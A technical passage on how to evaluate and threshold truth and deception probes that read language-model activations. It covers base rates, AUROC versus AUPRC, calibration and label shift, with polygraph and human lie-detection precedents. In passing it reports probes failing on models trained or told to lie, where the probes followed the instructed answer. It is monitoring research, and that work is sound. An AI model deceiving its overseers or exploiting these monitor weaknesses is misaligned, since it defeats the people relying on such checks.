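McDermott and colleagues' objection starts from a formula for AUPRC. It averages over the same thresholds as their AUROC formula, one at each false statement's score, but adds two terms, the share of true statements and the share flagged:

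AUPRC = 1 − (share true) × average of (false-positive rate / share flagged)

The share of true statements in a test set is the same for every probe, so it can't affect which probe scores higher. Dividing by the share of statements flagged can, because that share is small at high thresholds, which makes false positives there count for more. AUPRC therefore differs from AUROC mainly in giving more weight to mistakes near the top of the ranking, whether or not the classes are balanced.

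The difference in weight can be large. Suppose a test has 20 false statements and 980 true ones. If the highest-scoring statement is true and the second is false, and an improved probe swaps them, AUROC rises by 1/(20 × 980), or 0.00005, and AUPRC rises by 0.025. If the probe instead swaps the last false statement, in 501st place, with the true one just above it, AUROC rises by the same amount, but AUPRC rises by only 0.000004, about 1/6,000 of its rise from the first swap.

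The better weighting depends on the use. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC for comparing models when nobody knows how harmful each kind of error is. They also recommend it when missing a positive is very harmful, because the threshold will then be low and mistakes at the top of the ranking won't matter. They recommend AUPRC when false positives are much worse than misses, as in choosing a few molecules for expensive laboratory tests. Sending a truth probe's highest-scoring statements to a small team of fact-checkers is a similar case.

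They also warn that AUPRC can favour groups in which positives are common. In a simulation, they gave two groups positive rates of 5% and 1% and repeatedly chose the best of 15 random reorderings of the scores. Choosing by AUROC improved ranking in both groups, while choosing by AUPRC improved it in the group with more positives and worsened it in the other. On four real datasets, where the groups' positive rates were closer together, the effect was mild and the results mixed.

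The same could happen with a truth probe if 30% of statements on obscure topics are false and 2% of those on familiar topics are. Most of the highest-scoring statements would be about obscure topics, so a builder who chose between probes by AUPRC would tend to pick the one that was better on those topics, even if it was worse on familiar ones.

The complaint that AUROC is misleadingly high when positives are rare is partly right. McDermott and colleagues accept that this can be a weakness in communicating results, but they argue that it doesn't matter for comparing models, because a comparison depends on which improvements a measure rewards and not on how high its values are. That is a good reason to use AUROC to choose between probes, but not to treat an AUROC of 0.92 as a forecast of how a probe will perform in use. To predict performance, a reader needs the true-positive and false-positive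 rates at the chosen threshold, from which they can calculate precision at any base rate.

### The precedent in human lie detection

Psychologists faced the same problem when they studied how well people detect lies. Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis, *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006), combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges who had no special training or aids. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time, recognising 61% of truths but only 47% of lies.

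In *Deception and Deception Detection*, the communication researcher Timothy Levine calls this difference the veracity effect, which he documented with Hee Sun Park and Steven McCornack in 1999. People tend to believe what they hear, so they are right more often about truths than about lies. Levine concludes that an average over truths and lies can mislead, and that accuracy findings at one base rate do not carry over to another. The first conclusion is also a criticism of balanced accuracy, because the 54% is the average of 61% on truths and 47% on lies.

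Most of these experiments used equal numbers of truths and lies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025), which reanalyses Bond and DePaulo's data, calls the even split ubiquitous. The formula Park and Levine proposed for predicting accuracy at other mixes is the same as the accuracy formula given earlier. Applying it and the precision formula to the meta-analysis gives the following results.

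| Share of lies | Accuracy | Share of "lie" verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 61% | 2.4% |
| 10% | 60% | 12% |
| 50% | 54% | 55% |
| 90% | 48% | 92% |

As lies become rarer, the judges' accuracy rises, even though their accusations become almost worthless. When 2% of statements are lies, an accusation raises the probability of a lie only to 2.4%.

In *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, Levine, Clare and colleagues tested the prediction about accuracy by varying the share of honest messages in three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 participants. In all three, accuracy rose linearly with that share, both for people who took part in the conversation and people who only watched.

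The formula assumes that people's rates of belief stay fixed, which is disputed. *Base Rates, Deception Detection, and Deception Theory*, a reply to a critique by Burgoon, describes a rival theory in which people do sense whether a speaker is honest. A truth probe with a fixed threshold can't become more likely to label a statement false because it has just processed several lies, so the formula has a firmer basis for probes than for people.

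The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives an example in which liars are extremely rare. The council was reviewing polygraph screening of staff at the Department of Energy's laboratories. It imagined testing 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, using a polygraph with an AUROC (which the council called the "accuracy index") of 0.90, better than it thought real polygraphs were likely to achieve. The table gives the council's counts at two thresholds and the measures calculated from them.

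| | Threshold set to catch most spies | Threshold set to limit false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 of 9,990 | 39 of 9,990 |
| Precision | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Accuracy | 84.0% | 99.5% |
| Balanced accuracy | 82.0% | 59.8% |

At the lower threshold, the polygraph's error rates are nearly the same as in the running example, but only one in 200 people who fail is a spy. At the higher threshold, the test classifies 99.5% of employees correctly but misses eight of the ten spies. Passing everyone without a test would be more accurate, at 99.9%.

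Passing the stricter test lowers the probability that an employee is a spy only from 0.10% to 0.08%. The National Research Council warned that officials who put too much faith in polygraphs might relax other precautions because employees had passed. A truth probe could create the same false confidence, because when the base rate of false statements is low, almost all unflagged statements are true whether or not the probe works.

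The council concluded that if agencies used polygraph screening at all, a failed test should lead only to further investigation. It noted that doctors sometimes screen for rare diseases with imperfect tests, but they either use a test much more accurate than the polygraph or follow a positive result with a better one. No such follow-up existed for the polygraph. Low precision may be tolerable when a probe flags a claim about a city, because a fact-checker can look it up in an atlas. A flag on a model's account of its own intentions is closer to the polygraph case, because the reviewer may have no better test to use.

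## Setting the threshold and correcting the probabilities

A probe trained on evenly split data produces probabilities and a default threshold that suit a stream in which half the statements are false. In the running example, those probabilities average 24% in a stream where 2% of statements are false. A builder with an estimate of the base rate can correct the probabilities without retraining the probe, then set a threshold based on how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss. The correction works only if the original probabilities were calibrated for evenly split data, and a high AUROC doesn't guarantee that.

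### Correcting a probability

Suppose a calibrated probe, trained on a balanced set, gives a statement a 90% probability of being false, and the base rate in use is 10%. The correction has four steps:

1. Turn the probability into odds: 0.9/0.1 = 9.
2. Multiply by the odds of falsehood in use: 9 × (0.1/0.9) = 1.
3. Divide by the odds of falsehood in training, which are 1 for a balanced set: 1/1 = 1.
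4. Turn the odds back into a probability: 1/(1 + 1) = 50%.

At a base rate of 2%, the second step gives 9 × (0.02/0.98) = 0.18, which is a probability of 16%.

| Probability from the balanced probe | Corrected, 2% false | 10% false | 90% false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 50% |
| 50% | 2% | 10% | 90% |
| 90% | 16% | 50% | 98.8% |
| 99% | 67% | 92% | 99.9% |

The correction follows from Bayes' rule. A calibrated probe's odds that a statement is false are the odds of false to true statements in the training set multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common an activation is among false statements than among true ones. Dividing by the training odds leaves the likelihood ratio, and multiplying that by the odds in use gives the correct odds for the new stream. This assumes prior shift, meaning that the likelihood ratio is the same in use as in training.

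Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the same correction as a single formula. If p is the probability at base rate b, the probability at a new base rate b′ is

p′ = b′(p − pb) / (b − pb + b′p − bb′)

Elkan adds that a builder who doesn't yet know the base rate can reasonably train on an even split and apply the formula later. This is another argument for balanced training, provided someone applies the formula.

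In log odds, the correction adds a constant to every score, −2.20 at a base rate of 10% and −3.89 at 2%. This reverses the shift in the intercept that sampling by label causes. Because every score moves by the same amount, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same.

If the builder used class weights, the "odds in training" are the ratio of the classes' total weights, not the ratio of their statement counts. The weights in Tyagi and Heimersheim's linear probes make the two totals equal, so the odds to divide by are 1. Dividing instead by 10/1,750, the ratio of positives to negatives in one training set, would make the corrected odds 175 times too high. If the builder calibrates the probe on a separate set of statements, the odds to divide by are those in that set.

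An uncertain base rate makes the corrected probabilities uncertain too. From the earlier sample of 500 labelled statements, we estimated a base rate between 1.1% and 3.6%. If the balanced probe scores a statement at 90%, the corrected probability is between 9% and 25%.

### Estimating the base rate from the scores

A builder without labels from the stream can estimate the base rate from the probe's scores. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) describes the best-known method. The builder takes the training share as a first guess at the base rate, corrects every statement's probability to that guess, uses the average of the corrected probabilities as the next guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing. This is a case of expectation-maximisation, a general procedure for finding the parameter values that make the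 observed data most probable.

In the running example, where 10% of the stream is false, the first five guesses are 50%, 28%, 19%, 14% and 12%, and after ten rounds the guess is within about 0.1 percentage points of 10%. Each average is lower than the guess that produced it because a typical statement in the stream looks more like a true statement than a false one.

Saerens and colleagues tested their method on artificial data with 20 features. They trained a small neural network on 500 cases of each class, then applied it to sets of 1,000 cases with different class proportions, repeating the experiment ten times. They compared their method with an older one based on the confusion matrix.

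| True share of the class | Iterative estimate | Confusion-matrix estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.7% | 18.1% |
| 30% | 33.0% | 34.4% |
| 50% | 49.2% | 49.0% |
| 70% | 66.8% | 64.8% |
| 90% | 85.6% | 80.9% |

Both methods pulled the estimates towards 50%. For the confusion matrix, a likely cause is that Saerens and colleagues measured the network's error rates on its training data, where networks usually make fewer mistakes than on new data. When the class is rare, subtracting a false-positive rate that is too low makes the estimate too high.

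Correcting the probabilities with the iterative estimate still improved the verdicts. At a true share of 10%, it raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% reached with the true share. An overestimate of 4.7 points would do more harm at a base rate of 2%, where it would make the odds of falsehood about 3.5 times their correct value.

The same paper gives a test of whether the base rate has changed. The test uses the ratio of the new data's likelihood under the estimated share to its likelihood under the training share. Twice the log of this ratio follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom if the base rate has not changed. The test detected a change in all ten runs at every uneven mix and in none at 50%.

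Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, revived the confusion-matrix method for modern classifiers. They give the example of a pneumonia detector trained when 0.1% of patients had the disease. If it suddenly diagnoses pneumonia in 5% of patients, the real rate may be higher still, because a detector trained when the disease was rare tends to label doubtful cases healthy.

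Their method looks for the factor by which each class has grown or shrunk. On a balanced test set, the running example's flags on false statements make up 42.1% of all statements, and its flags on true statements make up 7.9%. In a stream with 10% false statements, it flags 22.7%. If w_F and w_T are the factors for false and true statements,

0.421 w_F + 0.079 w_T = 0.227 (flagged)

0.079 w_F + 0.421 w_T = 0.773 (not flagged)

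The solution is w_F = 0.2 and w_T = 1.8, so the share of false statements has fallen from 50% to 10%. With two classes, this is the same calculation as the correction for the share of flags described earlier. The ratio of the factors, 0.2/1.8 = 1/9, is also the multiplier for the probe's odds.

Lipton and colleagues emphasise that their method works even with a biased or uncalibrated classifier. However, it becomes unreliable when the probe is weak, as the earlier correction does.

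Another version uses probabilities instead of verdicts, and *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) calls it the soft confusion matrix. The running example's probabilities average 22.5% on true statements and 77.5% on false ones. An average of 28% in the stream therefore implies a base rate of (28 − 22.5)/(77.5 − 22.5), or 10%.

The iterative method makes better use of the scores than counting flags does, but it depends on calibration. In the running example, with 10,000 unlabelled statements and a base rate of 2%, its standard error is about 0.3 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for a count of flags. Matching the iterative method's precision with labels alone would take about 2,200 labelled statements. These figures assume that the builder knows the calibration curve and the error rates exactly. In practice both come from a limited test set, so it is worth checking the estimate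 against even a small labelled sample.

In *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) compared the two approaches on images of handwritten digits, everyday objects and retinas. The iterative estimate did better than the confusion-matrix methods when they first calibrated the classifier with a method that could correct a general bias towards one class. They also proved that the procedure always reaches the best estimate, because the likelihood has no misleading local peaks, which Saerens and colleagues had worried it might.

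Alexandari and colleagues add a safeguard for imperfect calibration. They start from the average of the calibrated probabilities on the calibration set, rather than the share of false statements in it. If the stream has the same mix as the calibration set, the method then estimates no change, which isn't guaranteed otherwise.

### A threshold from the costs of errors

Once a statement has a corrected probability p of being false, the decision to flag it depends on what mistakes cost. Flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm), since the statement may be true. Leaving it has an expected cost of p × (cost of a miss). Flagging is cheaper when

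p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If both kinds of error are equally bad, the threshold is a corrected probability of 50%. In the running example, this moves the score threshold from 1 to 2.10 when 10% of statements are false and to 2.95 when 2% are. A linear discriminant trained on those mixes would have the same thresholds.

| Base rate | Threshold | Recall | Precision | Errors per 10,000 | Errors with threshold at 1 | Errors if all statements get the commoner verdict |
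|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.95 | 17% | 69% | 181 | 1,587 | 200 |
| 10% | 2.10 | 46% | 74% | 701 | 1,587 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 84% | 84% | 1,587 | 1,587 | 5,000 |
| 90% | −0.10 | 98% | 94% | 701 | 1,587 | 1,000 |

At a base rate of 2%, the probe makes 181 errors per 10,000 statements with the best threshold, compared with 200 if it never flags anything. This improvement is so small that the probe is hardly worth running unless misses are worse than false alarms.

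Leaving the threshold at 1 is the best choice at a 2% base rate only if a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, and at a 10% base rate only if it is nine times as bad. The same applies to Youden's threshold, which maximises the sum of the true-positive and true-negative rates. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) uses Youden's threshold for the detectors it compares with its probes, and a fixed probability of 0.5 for the probes. Neither threshold depends on the base rate or the relative harm of the two errors in a particular use.

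A builder who has no idea what the base rate is can use the min-max rule, which Saerens and colleagues mention as an alternative to estimating it. The rule is to use the threshold that is best for the least favourable base rate. In the running example with equal costs, that base rate is 50%, so the threshold stays at 1. The probe then misclassifies 15.9% of statements at any base rate. This guarantee is of little use to a builder who is fairly sure that false statements are rare.

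### Cheap checks and costly deletions

The threshold depends more on what happens to a flagged statement than on the base rate. Suppose a person checks every flagged statement. Each check costs $1, whether the flag was right or wrong, and always gives the right answer. A false statement that gets through costs $20. If p is the probability that a statement is false, checking it is worthwhile when p × $20 is more than $1, or when p is above 5%.

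Suppose instead that software deletes flagged statements, and that losing a true statement is nine times as bad as keeping a false one. The formula gives a threshold of 9/(9 + 1), or 90%.

| Consequence of a flag | Lowest corrected probability for a flag | Recall and precision at 2% false | Recall and precision at 10% false |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 check, $20 miss | 5% | 70% and 17% | 92% and 28% |
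| Equal costs | 50% | 17% and 69% | 46% and 74% |
| Deletion, false alarm nine times as bad as a miss | 90% | 2% and 94% | 12% and 95% |

For 10,000 statements at a 2% base rate, the cheap check costs $829 for reviews and about $1,200 for the 60 false statements that the probe misses. Checking nothing would cost $4,000 for the 200 false statements, and checking everything would cost $10,000. A precision of 17% is therefore no reason to raise the threshold. Automatic deletion would remove only about 4 of the 200 false statements, so a builder would do better to find a way to check statements instead.

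Elkan warns that people often assign contradictory costs because they measure them from different baselines. In a dataset of German credit applicants, the published costs of refusing a loan are 0 for a bad customer and 1 for a good one, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases. Forgetting that a reviewer must also spend time on correct flags is a similar mistake. If each review costs $10 and a miss costs $20, the right threshold is 50%, but counting the $10 only for false alarms gives 10/(10 + 20), or 33%.

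How much an error matters can also vary from one statement to the next. Elkan's example is a bank deciding whether to refuse a card payment. The bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment, loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one, loses the whole amount by approving a fraudulent one, and earns 2% by approving a legitimate one. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is above 15%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above 4%. For the same reason, a probe's user might flag a claim about a drug dose at a lower probability of being false than a claim about a film's release date.

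Some builders try to get the right threshold by changing the training mix instead. Elkan proves that multiplying the number of true training statements by t/(1 − t) makes a probe with a default threshold of 50% behave as if its threshold were t. For the 5% threshold, this means keeping one true statement in 19. But Elkan recommends training on the data as given and calculating the decision from the probabilities. For a truth probe, this also avoids the extra noise from discarding true statements.

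A system can combine checks and deletions by using two thresholds. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a cascade in which a probe that needs little compute classifies the clear cases. The uncertain cases, which score between the two thresholds, go to a classifier that needs more compute. Widening the gap between the thresholds sends more cases to the second classifier and uses more compute.

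The same calculation gives the thresholds for a cascade. If a check costs $1, a miss costs $20 and deleting a true statement costs $180, checking is the cheapest option when the corrected probability that a statement is false is between 5% and 99.4%. In the running example at 2% false, the upper limit corresponds to a score of 5.54. Only about one false statement in 5,000 scores higher, so the probe would almost never delete anything without a check.

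### A fixed false-positive rate

Many researchers set the threshold so that the probe flags 1% of ordinary chat, which lets them avoid considering base rates or how harmful each kind of error is. Cooney and colleagues use chat from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions with written responses. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) uses 10,000 Alpaca samples, then applies the threshold to what Chinese language models say about censored subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests.

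This method needs no examples of false statements, and it makes the number of false alarms predictable. A service with a million true statements a day can expect to flag about 10,000 of them, and can hire reviewers accordingly. In the running example, the threshold is 2.33 and the recall is 37%.

| Base rate | Precision at a 1% false-positive rate | Cost ratio that would justify this threshold |
|---|---|---|
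| 2% | 43% | a miss costs 3.4 times as much as a false alarm |
| 10% | 81% | a false alarm costs 1.6 times as much as a miss |
| 90% | 99.7% | a false alarm costs 128 times as much as a miss |

The last column shows that a fixed rate implies very different priorities in different streams. It makes sense when falsehoods are rare and someone will check them. When 90% of statements are false, it misses 63% of them to avoid errors on the few true ones.

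A strict threshold also lowers balanced accuracy. This could explain most of the near-chance result of Cooney and colleagues' probe on models trained to lie. A probe with the same AUROC, normally distributed scores in each class, and a 1% false-positive rate would have a balanced accuracy of only 0.54.

The reference chat has to resemble the true statements the probe will score in use. Answers to everyday instructions may score differently from true statements about politics, so a threshold that gives a 1% false-positive rate on the chat may give a different rate on politics. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* deals with this by counting false positives separately on different kinds of harmless traffic, including long random conversations and short prompts that tend to trigger detectors.

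The reference chat may also contain falsehoods. If 2% of it is false in the running example, the threshold that flags 1% of the whole collection rises from 2.33 to 2.60. This lowers the false-positive rate from 1% to about 0.5% and recall from 37% to 27%.

Small errors in setting the threshold can have large effects. Cooney and colleagues found this when they tried to replicate an earlier deception probe at the UK's AI Security Institute. The published method averaged the token scores in each response and set the threshold so that 1% of ordinary responses exceeded it. The released code instead pooled the tokens from all the responses and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of their individual scores. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the published recall of 96% on a set of role-playing scenarios only by using the code's method. When they calculated the threshold per response, recall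 fell to 73.2%.

Since the correction lowered recall, the original threshold must have been too low, so the probe was flagging more than 1% of ordinary responses. This is surprising, because averages usually vary less than individual tokens. A few very short responses with high scores may explain this. Suppose 98 responses have 100 tokens each and two have a single, high-scoring token. Those two are 2% of the responses but only 0.02% of the tokens, so they raise the 99th percentile of responses and hardly affect the 99th percentile of tokens.

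A two-normal model gives a rough estimate of the consequences. A probe with 73.2% recall at a true 1% false-positive rate would need a false-positive rate of about 12% to reach 96% recall. At a base rate of 2%, a user who trusted the published figures would expect 66% of flags to be right, but only 14% would be.

Recall can be very sensitive to the threshold even when the threshold is chosen by the right procedure. For the falsification probe in *AgentDecept*, lowering the false-positive rate from 2% to 1% cut recall from 56.8% to 18.9%, even though the probe's AUROC was 0.979. In the running example, the same change lowers recall only from 48% to 37%.

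The *AgentDecept* figures come from 37 runs. The probe caught 21 of them at the looser threshold and 7 at the stricter one. The 95% intervals for the share caught are 41% to 71% and 9% to 34%, so the drop is real but its size is uncertain. At a 5% rate, the probe caught all 37.

Those false-positive rates are per turn, and a run in the benchmark has 16 turns on average. If false alarms were independent, a 2% rate per turn would produce at least one false alarm in 28% of honest runs of that length, and a 1% rate would do so in 15%. A user who acts on whole runs should therefore set the threshold using whole runs rather than single turns.

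### Good ranking with bad calibration

Multiplying all the log odds from the running example's balanced probe by three doesn't change the ranking of statements, so the AUROC is still 0.92. The default threshold is also still 1. But a statement with a score of 2, which has an 88% probability of being false in a balanced set, now gets a probability of 99.8%.

Correcting for the base rate makes this overconfidence much more harmful. At a base rate of 2%, the right corrected probability for that statement is 13%, but the overconfident probe gives 89%. A user who considers false alarms and misses equally bad would flag everything above a corrected probability of 50%, but the overconfidence would lead them to set the threshold at 1.65 instead of 2.95. Only 21% of the flags would be right, and the probe would make 559 errors per 10,000 statements, almost three times as many as if it never flagged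 anything.

Overconfidence of this kind is a real risk for truth probes trained without a penalty, since their weights can grow without limit. The usual remedy is Platt scaling. The builder takes labelled statements that the probe has not seen in training and fits a logistic regression with the probe's score as its only input:

probability = 1/(1 + e^(−(A × score + B)))

In Platt scaling, A corrects scores that are too extreme or too cautious, and B corrects a general tendency towards one verdict. For the overconfident probe, A would be about 1/3 and B about 0. Platt scaling also turns a difference-of-means score into a probability. It fits only two numbers, so it needs far less data than the probe does. The ranking of scores stays the same as long as A is positive.

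A simpler method, temperature scaling, divides the log odds by a constant and has no equivalent of B. Alexandari and colleagues found that its probabilities were often biased towards some classes, which made estimates of a new class mix worse. Their preferred method reduces to Platt scaling with only two classes.

Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort predictions into bins by probability, then average the gap between the mean prediction and the observed frequency across bins. *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026) reports that calibration reduced the ECE of its activation-based hallucination detector from 0.142 to 0.031. The paper used validation data for both the calibration and the threshold, and kept the test data for the final evaluation. Choosing either on the test data would make the results look better than they are.

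A detector can have a low ECE without being useful. If 2% of statements are false, giving every statement a 2% probability of being false is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the user decide which ones to check. Among the six hallucination detectors that Cherif compared, the best calibrated, with an ECE of 0.083, was based on how much the meaning varied across repeated answers. Cherif had to reverse its raw scores first, because they rated correct answers as more suspect than wrong ones. A different detector, which asked the model to evaluate its own answer, was best at ranking answers.

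Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, tested calibration in truth probes directly. They trained four kinds of probe on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for simple factual statements: logistic regression, a small neural network, a difference-of-means probe and a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary with the widest margin. They then applied the probes to exam questions and trivia. They used Platt scaling only for the support vector machine, because it doesn't produce probabilities by itself.

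The support vector machine had the best classification and calibration of the four on these questions. Bao and colleagues credit both its method of finding the boundary and Platt scaling, but they didn't apply Platt scaling to the other three in the same way, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. They fitted the scaling by cross-validation on the factual statements, and it carried over reasonably well to the questions.

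When Bao and colleagues gave the language model a few worked examples before a question that came with a source text, some of the probes classified answers better but their calibration got worse. They suggest that the probes had become overconfident. A builder who changes the prompt should therefore check the calibration again, even if the AUROC has improved.

They also used the support vector machine to filter answers to trivia questions, keeping those with a probability of being true above 50%. Of all the sampled answers, 55.3% were correct. The probe kept 80.3% of the sample, and 64.1% of the answers it kept were correct. It therefore rejected about 35% of the wrong answers and 7% of the right ones. Right and wrong answers were almost evenly split, so the probabilities needed little correction for the base rate, but the default threshold still let through almost two-thirds of the wrong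 answers. Someone who cared more about catching wrong answers than about keeping right ones could reject answers at a lower probability of being false, without changing the probe.

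## When more than the base rate changes

Every correction for the base rate assumes prior shift, which means that false statements in use have activations like those of the false statements in the test, and likewise for true statements. The next table shows three ways this assumption can fail in the running example. In every row, 10% of the statements in the stream are false and the threshold is 1. The last column gives the base rate that a builder would estimate from the share of statements flagged, using the error rates from the balanced test.

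| Change in the stream | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Precision | AUROC | Estimated base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 16% | 37% | 0.92 | 10% |
| False statements score 1 lower | 50% | 16% | 26% | 0.76 | 5% |
| All statements score 1 lower | 50% | 2% | 71% | 0.92 | −13% |
| A fifth of true statements score like false ones | 84% | 30% | 24% | 0.84 | 28% |

If all statements score 1 lower, moving the threshold from 1 to 0 restores the original error rates. In the other two cases, the classes overlap more than they did in the test, and changing the threshold cannot undo that.

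### Invented falsehoods and a model's own errors

Swapping in random values can produce absurd falsehoods, such as a sentence in Azaria and Mitchell's data in which zebras fly, but a language model's own errors are usually plausible. The model may also have learned a false claim as true, in which case its activations for that claim may look like those for a true statement.

*Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* tested probes on more plausible falsehoods. For five of Azaria and Mitchell's topics, it used false values to which the probed model assigned about the same probability as the true ones. Probes trained on the original sentences, using layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, averaged 83% accuracy on the original versions of these topics and 74% on the new ones. On animals, accuracy fell from 79% to 58%. The plausible falsehoods may not explain the whole drop, because the new sets are small (116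 animal sentences for Llama) and leave out true statements to which the model assigned low probability.

Azaria and Mitchell had already tested their probes on sentences that a model wrote. They gave OPT-6.7B a true statement that was not in their dataset and let it write the next sentence, always taking the most probable word. After they removed sentences that made no factual claim, 245 remained. Three people checked each one on the web, and the majority verdict became the label. By these labels, 48.6% of the sentences were true, so the base rate was almost the same as in training.

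The probes, trained on all six topics, nevertheless called about 70% of these sentences true. Accuracy ranged from 56% to 64%, depending on the layer. If the 70% figure holds for the layer 28 probe, which was the most accurate, it called about 44% of the false sentences and 15% of the true ones false.

Azaria and Mitchell then used 30% of the sentences to choose a new threshold and tested the probes on the rest. The threshold for calling a sentence true rose from 0.5 to between 0.81 and 0.91, and accuracy rose to between 65% and 71%. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* repeated the experiment with 20 new probes per layer and got similar results.

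A change in the base rate can't explain thresholds this high. If a probe is calibrated for an even split and both kinds of error are equally bad, the best threshold for calling a statement true equals the share of statements that are false. Thresholds of 0.81 to 0.91 would be best if 81% to 91% of the sentences were false, but only 51.4% were. Poor calibration may partly explain why the thresholds were so high.

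Correcting for the base rate would have made the probe's results worse. The layer 20 probe averaged 71% accuracy on topics left out of training. Suppose it was equally accurate on true and false statements about those topics, giving a true-positive rate of 71% and a false-positive rate of 29%. If it flagged 30% of the model's sentences, the estimated base rate of false sentences would be (30 − 29)/(71 − 29), or about 2%. Adjusting the probabilities for that base rate would make the probe flag even fewer sentences, although it was already missing most of the false ones.

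Azaria and Mitchell suggest that the probes classified any plausible sentence as true. They also note that the model's sentences were less clear-cut than those made from tables. For example, all three judges marked as false a sentence saying that Lima gets an average of one hour of sunshine a day, but this is true in winter.

The best AUROC on these sentences was 0.76. If the scores in each class are normally distributed, that corresponds to an accuracy of about 69% at the best threshold, so the new threshold was roughly as accurate as any threshold could be on these scores.

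A new threshold doesn't always help. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* also trained probes on models' answers to trivia questions and tested them on answers to questions from different quiz sources. Average accuracy was between 55% and 59% across layers and models, and choosing a new threshold didn't significantly improve it. These probes were trained on model-written text, so the change from table-based sentences can't be the only problem.

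Other changes in the statements also affect probes. Marks and Tegmark cite Levinstein and Herrmann's finding that Azaria and Mitchell's probes fail on statements containing "not". *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reviews further failures on new subjects and on models told to deceive, where probes followed the instructed answer rather than the truth. It also describes work in which probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on new data, while probes trained on more than 40 varied datasets were much more reliable.

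### Different kinds of error

A probe may detect some kinds of error much better than others. Suppose that a share π₁ of false statements are errors of one kind and a share π₂ are errors of another. The random false statement in the definition of AUROC is then of the first kind with probability π₁, so

AUROC = π₁ × AUROC₁ + π₂ × AUROC₂

where AUROC₁ and AUROC₂ each compare one kind of error with all the true statements. The true-positive rate at a fixed threshold is a weighted average in the same way. Both can change when a model makes different mistakes, even if the base rate and the probe stay the same.

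These shares differ widely between models. For example, Darshan and colleagues found that repeated wrong answers made up 16% to 77% of errors. One model was asked three times which sport Masahito Noto plays and answered baseball every time, but Noto is a footballer. The table shows how well disagreement between answers on TriviaQA detected repeated errors and errors in which the answers varied. The overall AUROC is calculated from the formula.

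| Model | Share of errors that are repeated | AUROC, repeated errors | AUROC, varying errors | Overall AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | 77% | 0.51 | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77% | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Dream 7B | 30% | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

The detector works best overall on Dream, but for each kind of error taken separately, its AUROC is at most 0.01 higher on Dream than on LLaDA. If Dream's errors were repeated as often as LLaDA's, its overall AUROC on Dream would fall from 0.77 to 0.59. The figures for Dream come from only 200 questions.

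The gap in detection between the two kinds of error is partly circular, because disagreement between answers is used both to define the kinds and to detect the errors. Darshan and colleagues therefore tested other signals on the same groups. A detector based on differences in wording between whole responses still did better on varying errors than on the other kind in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, by 0.13 to 0.29 in AUROC. For LLaDA, a detector that used only information from generating a single answer also did better on varying errors, by 0.09 to 0.12.

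The same weakness appears in probes that read activations. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) called an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning as the model's most probable answer. They trained and tested probes on self-consistent errors and other errors separately, with equal numbers of each. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, the AUROC was 0.79 for self-consistent errors and 0.92 for the others. Across four models and two datasets, the gap was 0.06 to 0.14 when the training and test questions came from the same dataset, and 0.08 to 0.18 when they came from different ones.

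Larger models made fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Replacing a model with a larger one could therefore lower both the base rate and the share of errors that the probe catches. A builder who updated only the base rate would overestimate the probe's recall.

A second model can help, because different models rarely make the same errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues combined the original probe with one that read another model's activations for the same answer, which raised the AUROC for detecting Llama 3.1 8B's self-consistent errors on science questions from 0.79 to 0.87.

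### True statements and harmless text that look false

The false-positive rate is also a weighted average over the kinds of text that should not be flagged. Test sets for truth probes usually contain only short factual statements, but a language model also writes stories, code and solutions to puzzles.

A linear lie detector for Mistral-7B was trained on the model's activations when it was prompted to produce true or false statements based on Azaria and Mitchell's sentences. The detector separated requested lies from requested facts and also reacted to made-up answers about things that don't exist. But it also reacted to fiction and to correct code and arithmetic. It reacted much more strongly to a request for a program that prints "do as i say" ten times than to a request for one that prints "hello world". It seemed to detect anything other than the recall of familiar facts.

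Adding pairs of fiction and lies to the training data, with the fiction labelled honest, largely stopped the false alarms on fiction, but those on code and reasoning remained. A detector built the same way for another model, Phi-3, did not react strongly to fiction or code, but it also missed made-up answers. Results from one model are therefore a poor guide to false alarms on another.

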